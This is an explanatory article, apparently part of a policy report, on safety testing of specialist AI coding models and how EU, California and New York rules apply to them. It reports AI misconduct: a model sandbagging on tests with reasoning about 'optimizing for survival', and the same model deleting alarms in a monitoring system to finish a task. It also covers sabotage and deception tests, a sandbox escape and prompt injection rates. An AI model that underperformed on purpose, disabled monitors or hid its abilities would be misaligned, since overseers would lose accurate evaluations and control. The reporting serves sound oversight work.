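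A low score can come from refusals as well as ignorance. On OpenAI's questions about hands-on biological knowledge, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, so its score understated its knowledge. The rate was 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI counts such answers as correct when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, so that refusals don't hide what the model knows. The low rate for GPT-5.2-Codex also suggests that specialisation may make a model less likely to refuse without removing its knowledge, although the tests weren't designed to show this.

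Some models also give worse answers than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. If a code-only model sandbagged only outside programming, its test results would look the same as those of a model that lacked ability in other subjects.

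Light retraining can help to tell hidden ability from missing ability. The tester trains the model briefly on harmless general text and watches how fast its scores rise. A control model that never learned the subject gets the same training. If the specialist needs *n_S* tokens to reach a chosen score and the control needs *n_C*, the saving is:

saving = 1 − *n_S* / *n_C*

If the specialist reaches the score after 2 million tokens and the control after 50 million, the saving is 96%. That would be strong evidence that the specialist had kept most of the knowledge. A saving near zero would support the claim that the specialist had lost the knowledge.

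The hard part is finding a suitable control model. It should match the specialist in size and coding skill, because otherwise it may learn more slowly for unrelated reasons, but nobody is likely to train a second trillion-parameter model just for this test. A developer could compare smaller models made with the same recipe, though the result might not hold for the large one. The test also needs enough retraining. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of related material to attack filtered models, so a test that stopped after 2 million could miss what a determined attacker would recover.

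How much this matters depends on who can retrain the model. If a company publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, people will use retrained versions. If it does neither, the test is still a useful check on the prompting, but the model's behaviour as released matters more.

### What developers have published

The table compares what OpenAI, Cursor and Cognition have reported about four specialist coding models. The Composer 2 entries describe the main text of its technical report, and the SWE-2.1 entries describe its launch announcement.

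| Area | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Composer 2 | SWE-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in conversation | Results | Results | Nothing | Nothing |
| Biology and chemistry | Rating carried over from GPT-5 | Four tests | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cyber | Rating without scores | Three tests, plus outside tests | Nothing | Scores on public benchmarks |
| Persuasion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
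| Unwanted actions by an agent | Resistance to hidden instructions | Destructive actions, sabotage, deception | Unneeded edits, response to interruptions | Sandbox escape |
| Automation of AI research | Nothing | Two tests | Nothing | Nothing |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) covers GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with more reinforcement learning on coding tasks. OpenAI treated the model as High risk in biology because it had treated GPT-5 that way, and kept the same safeguards without publishing new biology results. This is a reasonable way to treat inherited risk, since it assumes the worse case. OpenAI said the model had improved significantly in cyber tests but remained below the High threshold. It gave no scores, so readers can't judge how close the model came to that threshold.

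Most of the figures in the addendum measure refusals. GPT-5-Codex scored 100% on refusing requests for malware, and its results on harmful requests in conversation were close to GPT-5's. It also ignored 98% of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the material a model reads to redirect it. That may not be enough for an agent that reads many untrusted pages. If each attack had an independent 2% chance of working, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts.

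OpenAI was testing much more by the time it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It still published conversational safety results but said, largely correctly, that they didn't reflect the real risks of a model meant for coding. But these tests cost little to run, and they could reveal the kind of emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues produced by training models on insecure code.

The newer tests fit a coding agent better. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to destroy data when they came across the user's edits. During reinforcement learning, it therefore simulated a user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. It also created a test to check whether this training worked.

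Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex could sabotage another AI model, for example by training a hidden flaw into it. The average score for the best of ten attempts was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo had told the model to carry out the sabotage, so these scores measure ability rather than inclination. Apollo found low but nonzero rates of deception without such instructions. The tasks were short and didn't test whether the model could hide the sabotage from a watchful developer.

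Testers also need to read the records of what an agent did. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the software stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to get into the monitoring system, deleted the alarms and completed the task. From a pass mark alone, testers would not have known that the model had found a flaw in the test. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model kept trying similar methods without success.

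OpenAI's releases also show why a specialist coding model may need a test before general models do. OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex below High in cybersecurity, then treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The next month, it used safeguards for High cyber ability on a general-purpose model for the first time, with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those safeguards built on the ones for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes training and coding performance in detail, but its main text reports no tests of cyberattacks, biology or persuasion. During training, Cursor's software checked all internet traffic from the training environments and blocked requests that broke its rules. This limits accidents in training but doesn't show what a customer could do with the finished model.

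Cognition published more about SWE-2.1, including its exploit scores and the sandbox flaws the model found. It reported no biology or persuasion results, despite the model's broader training.

Cursor and Cognition may have run other tests privately. OpenAI could rely on its own earlier assessment of GPT-5, but Cursor and Cognition started from Moonshot AI's models, so they need either Moonshot's results or their own. Neither they nor OpenAI has published a test that retrains a specialist model to see whether it has kept its base model's general abilities.

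### Does code count as language?

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer's duties depend on whether its model is general-purpose. The Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks well, but doesn't specify how to measure these. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough criterion. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

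The guidelines count code as text, so a model that writes only Python meets the language condition. It may still not count as a general-purpose model, because the Commission makes an exception for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples, none of which is a coding model, include models for transcribing speech, reading text aloud, sharpening images, playing chess, predicting the weather and composing music. Each used 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold.

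A large coding agent that answers questions and writes plans would probably count as general-purpose, even if its developer argued that programming is one narrow skill, like transcription. A transcription model does the same thing with every recording, while a coding model may build a website, analyse a survey or simulate an engine. The Commission singles out language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that reason also applies to much of what coding models do. A small model that only completes lines of code has a better claim to the exception.

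JetBrains' Mellum is close to the compute threshold as well. The guidelines estimate training compute for an ordinary language model as:

*C* ≈ 6 · *P* · *D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. With Mellum's 4 billion parameters and exactly 4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9.6 × 10^22, just under the threshold. JetBrains says only that it used over 4 trillion tokens, and at about 4.2 trillion Mellum would cross the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a compute estimate alone may not show whether Mellum is above or below the threshold.

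A general-purpose model keeps that status when a system built on it limits its output. The model's provider keeps its duties even if the system is narrow, such as one that only turns text into SQL.

The EU AI Act mainly requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It requires safety evaluations only for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must also assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

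A provider can contest this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the burden of proof is on the provider. The Commission recommends supporting the case with benchmark results and details of the training data. It does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for an exemption, so a code-only filter would not help. Evidence that the coding model itself lacks dangerous abilities could.

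The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

### The one-third rule and Composer 2

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model doesn't automatically take on a provider's duties. Under the guidelines, it normally does so if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the modifier supplied a share *s* of the total compute, the condition is:

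*s* / (1 − *s*) > 1/3, which is the same as *s* > 1/4

If Robinson is right that the base model accounted for a quarter of Composer 2's total training compute, Cursor's own training used three times the base model's compute, or nine times the threshold. Cursor's 85% share of the compute for Composer 2.5 would be 17 times the threshold.

If the rule applies, Cursor would have to document its changes and publish a summary of the data it added. The public could then learn more about how much of that data was code, which Cursor hasn't disclosed. Cursor's duties would cover only its own training, not Moonshot's.

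The calculation depends on a rounded figure from the company, and The Decoder's version of it refers only to pretraining. It is also unclear which compute counts. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to produce attempts and only some to adjust the parameters. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which might exclude some of the compute used to produce attempts. But Cursor would have to exclude eight ninths of its compute to get down to the threshold, so a moderate error wouldn't change the result.

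Cursor may also not know how much compute Moonshot used. If it couldn't estimate the figure, the guidelines would set the threshold at a third of 10^23 operations if Kimi K2.5 had no systemic risk, and a third of 10^25 if it did. By the formula above, Cursor would cross the lower threshold after training the model's 32 billion active parameters on about 174 billion tokens, and the higher one after about 17 trillion. These token counts are approximate because the formula is for models that use all their parameters on every token.

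The one-third rule is only a guide to whether a modification has significantly changed a model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. Composer 2 would also have to remain general-purpose, and Cursor would need much better evidence than Sanger's remark about poems to argue that it had become too narrow.

Composer 2 might even fall into the systemic-risk category. When a developer starts from existing weights, the guidelines count the compute used to train those weights towards the total. If the base model, Kimi K2.5, supplied a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, the total would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations once Kimi K2.5's training exceeded 2.5 × 10^24. With 32 billion active parameters, Kimi K2.5 would reach that after training on about 13 trillion tokens. The Commission's examples include much smaller models trained on 36 trillion tokens, so it is quite possible that Composer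 2 passes the threshold. Cursor would then have to run the kind of safety evaluations that are missing from the main text of its report.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The law doesn't specify whether a coding model meets this definition.

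The phrase "designed for" concerns the developer's purpose, whereas the European test depends on what the model can do. A company that intended to build only a coding model might have a stronger argument in California, especially if it trained the model on code alone. The argument is weaker for a specialist, because its base was designed for general use and the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the legal total. Composer 2 is probably below the threshold of 10^26 operations anyway. If its base, Kimi K2.5, supplied a quarter of the compute, that base would have needed about 130 trillion training tokens for the total to reach the threshold.

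SB 53 doesn't prescribe specific tests either. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise the results when they release a new frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act also has a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined a frontier model by compute and cost, not generality, so a large enough code-trained model would have counted. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so a coding model's purpose is more likely to matter in New York too.

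Thresholds based on compute can miss a small specialized model that is good at cyberattacks. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect measure of ability, and it can place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk category on its own initiative. But it would need to know what the model can do, and the Act does not require developers of such models to run the safety evaluations that would show this.
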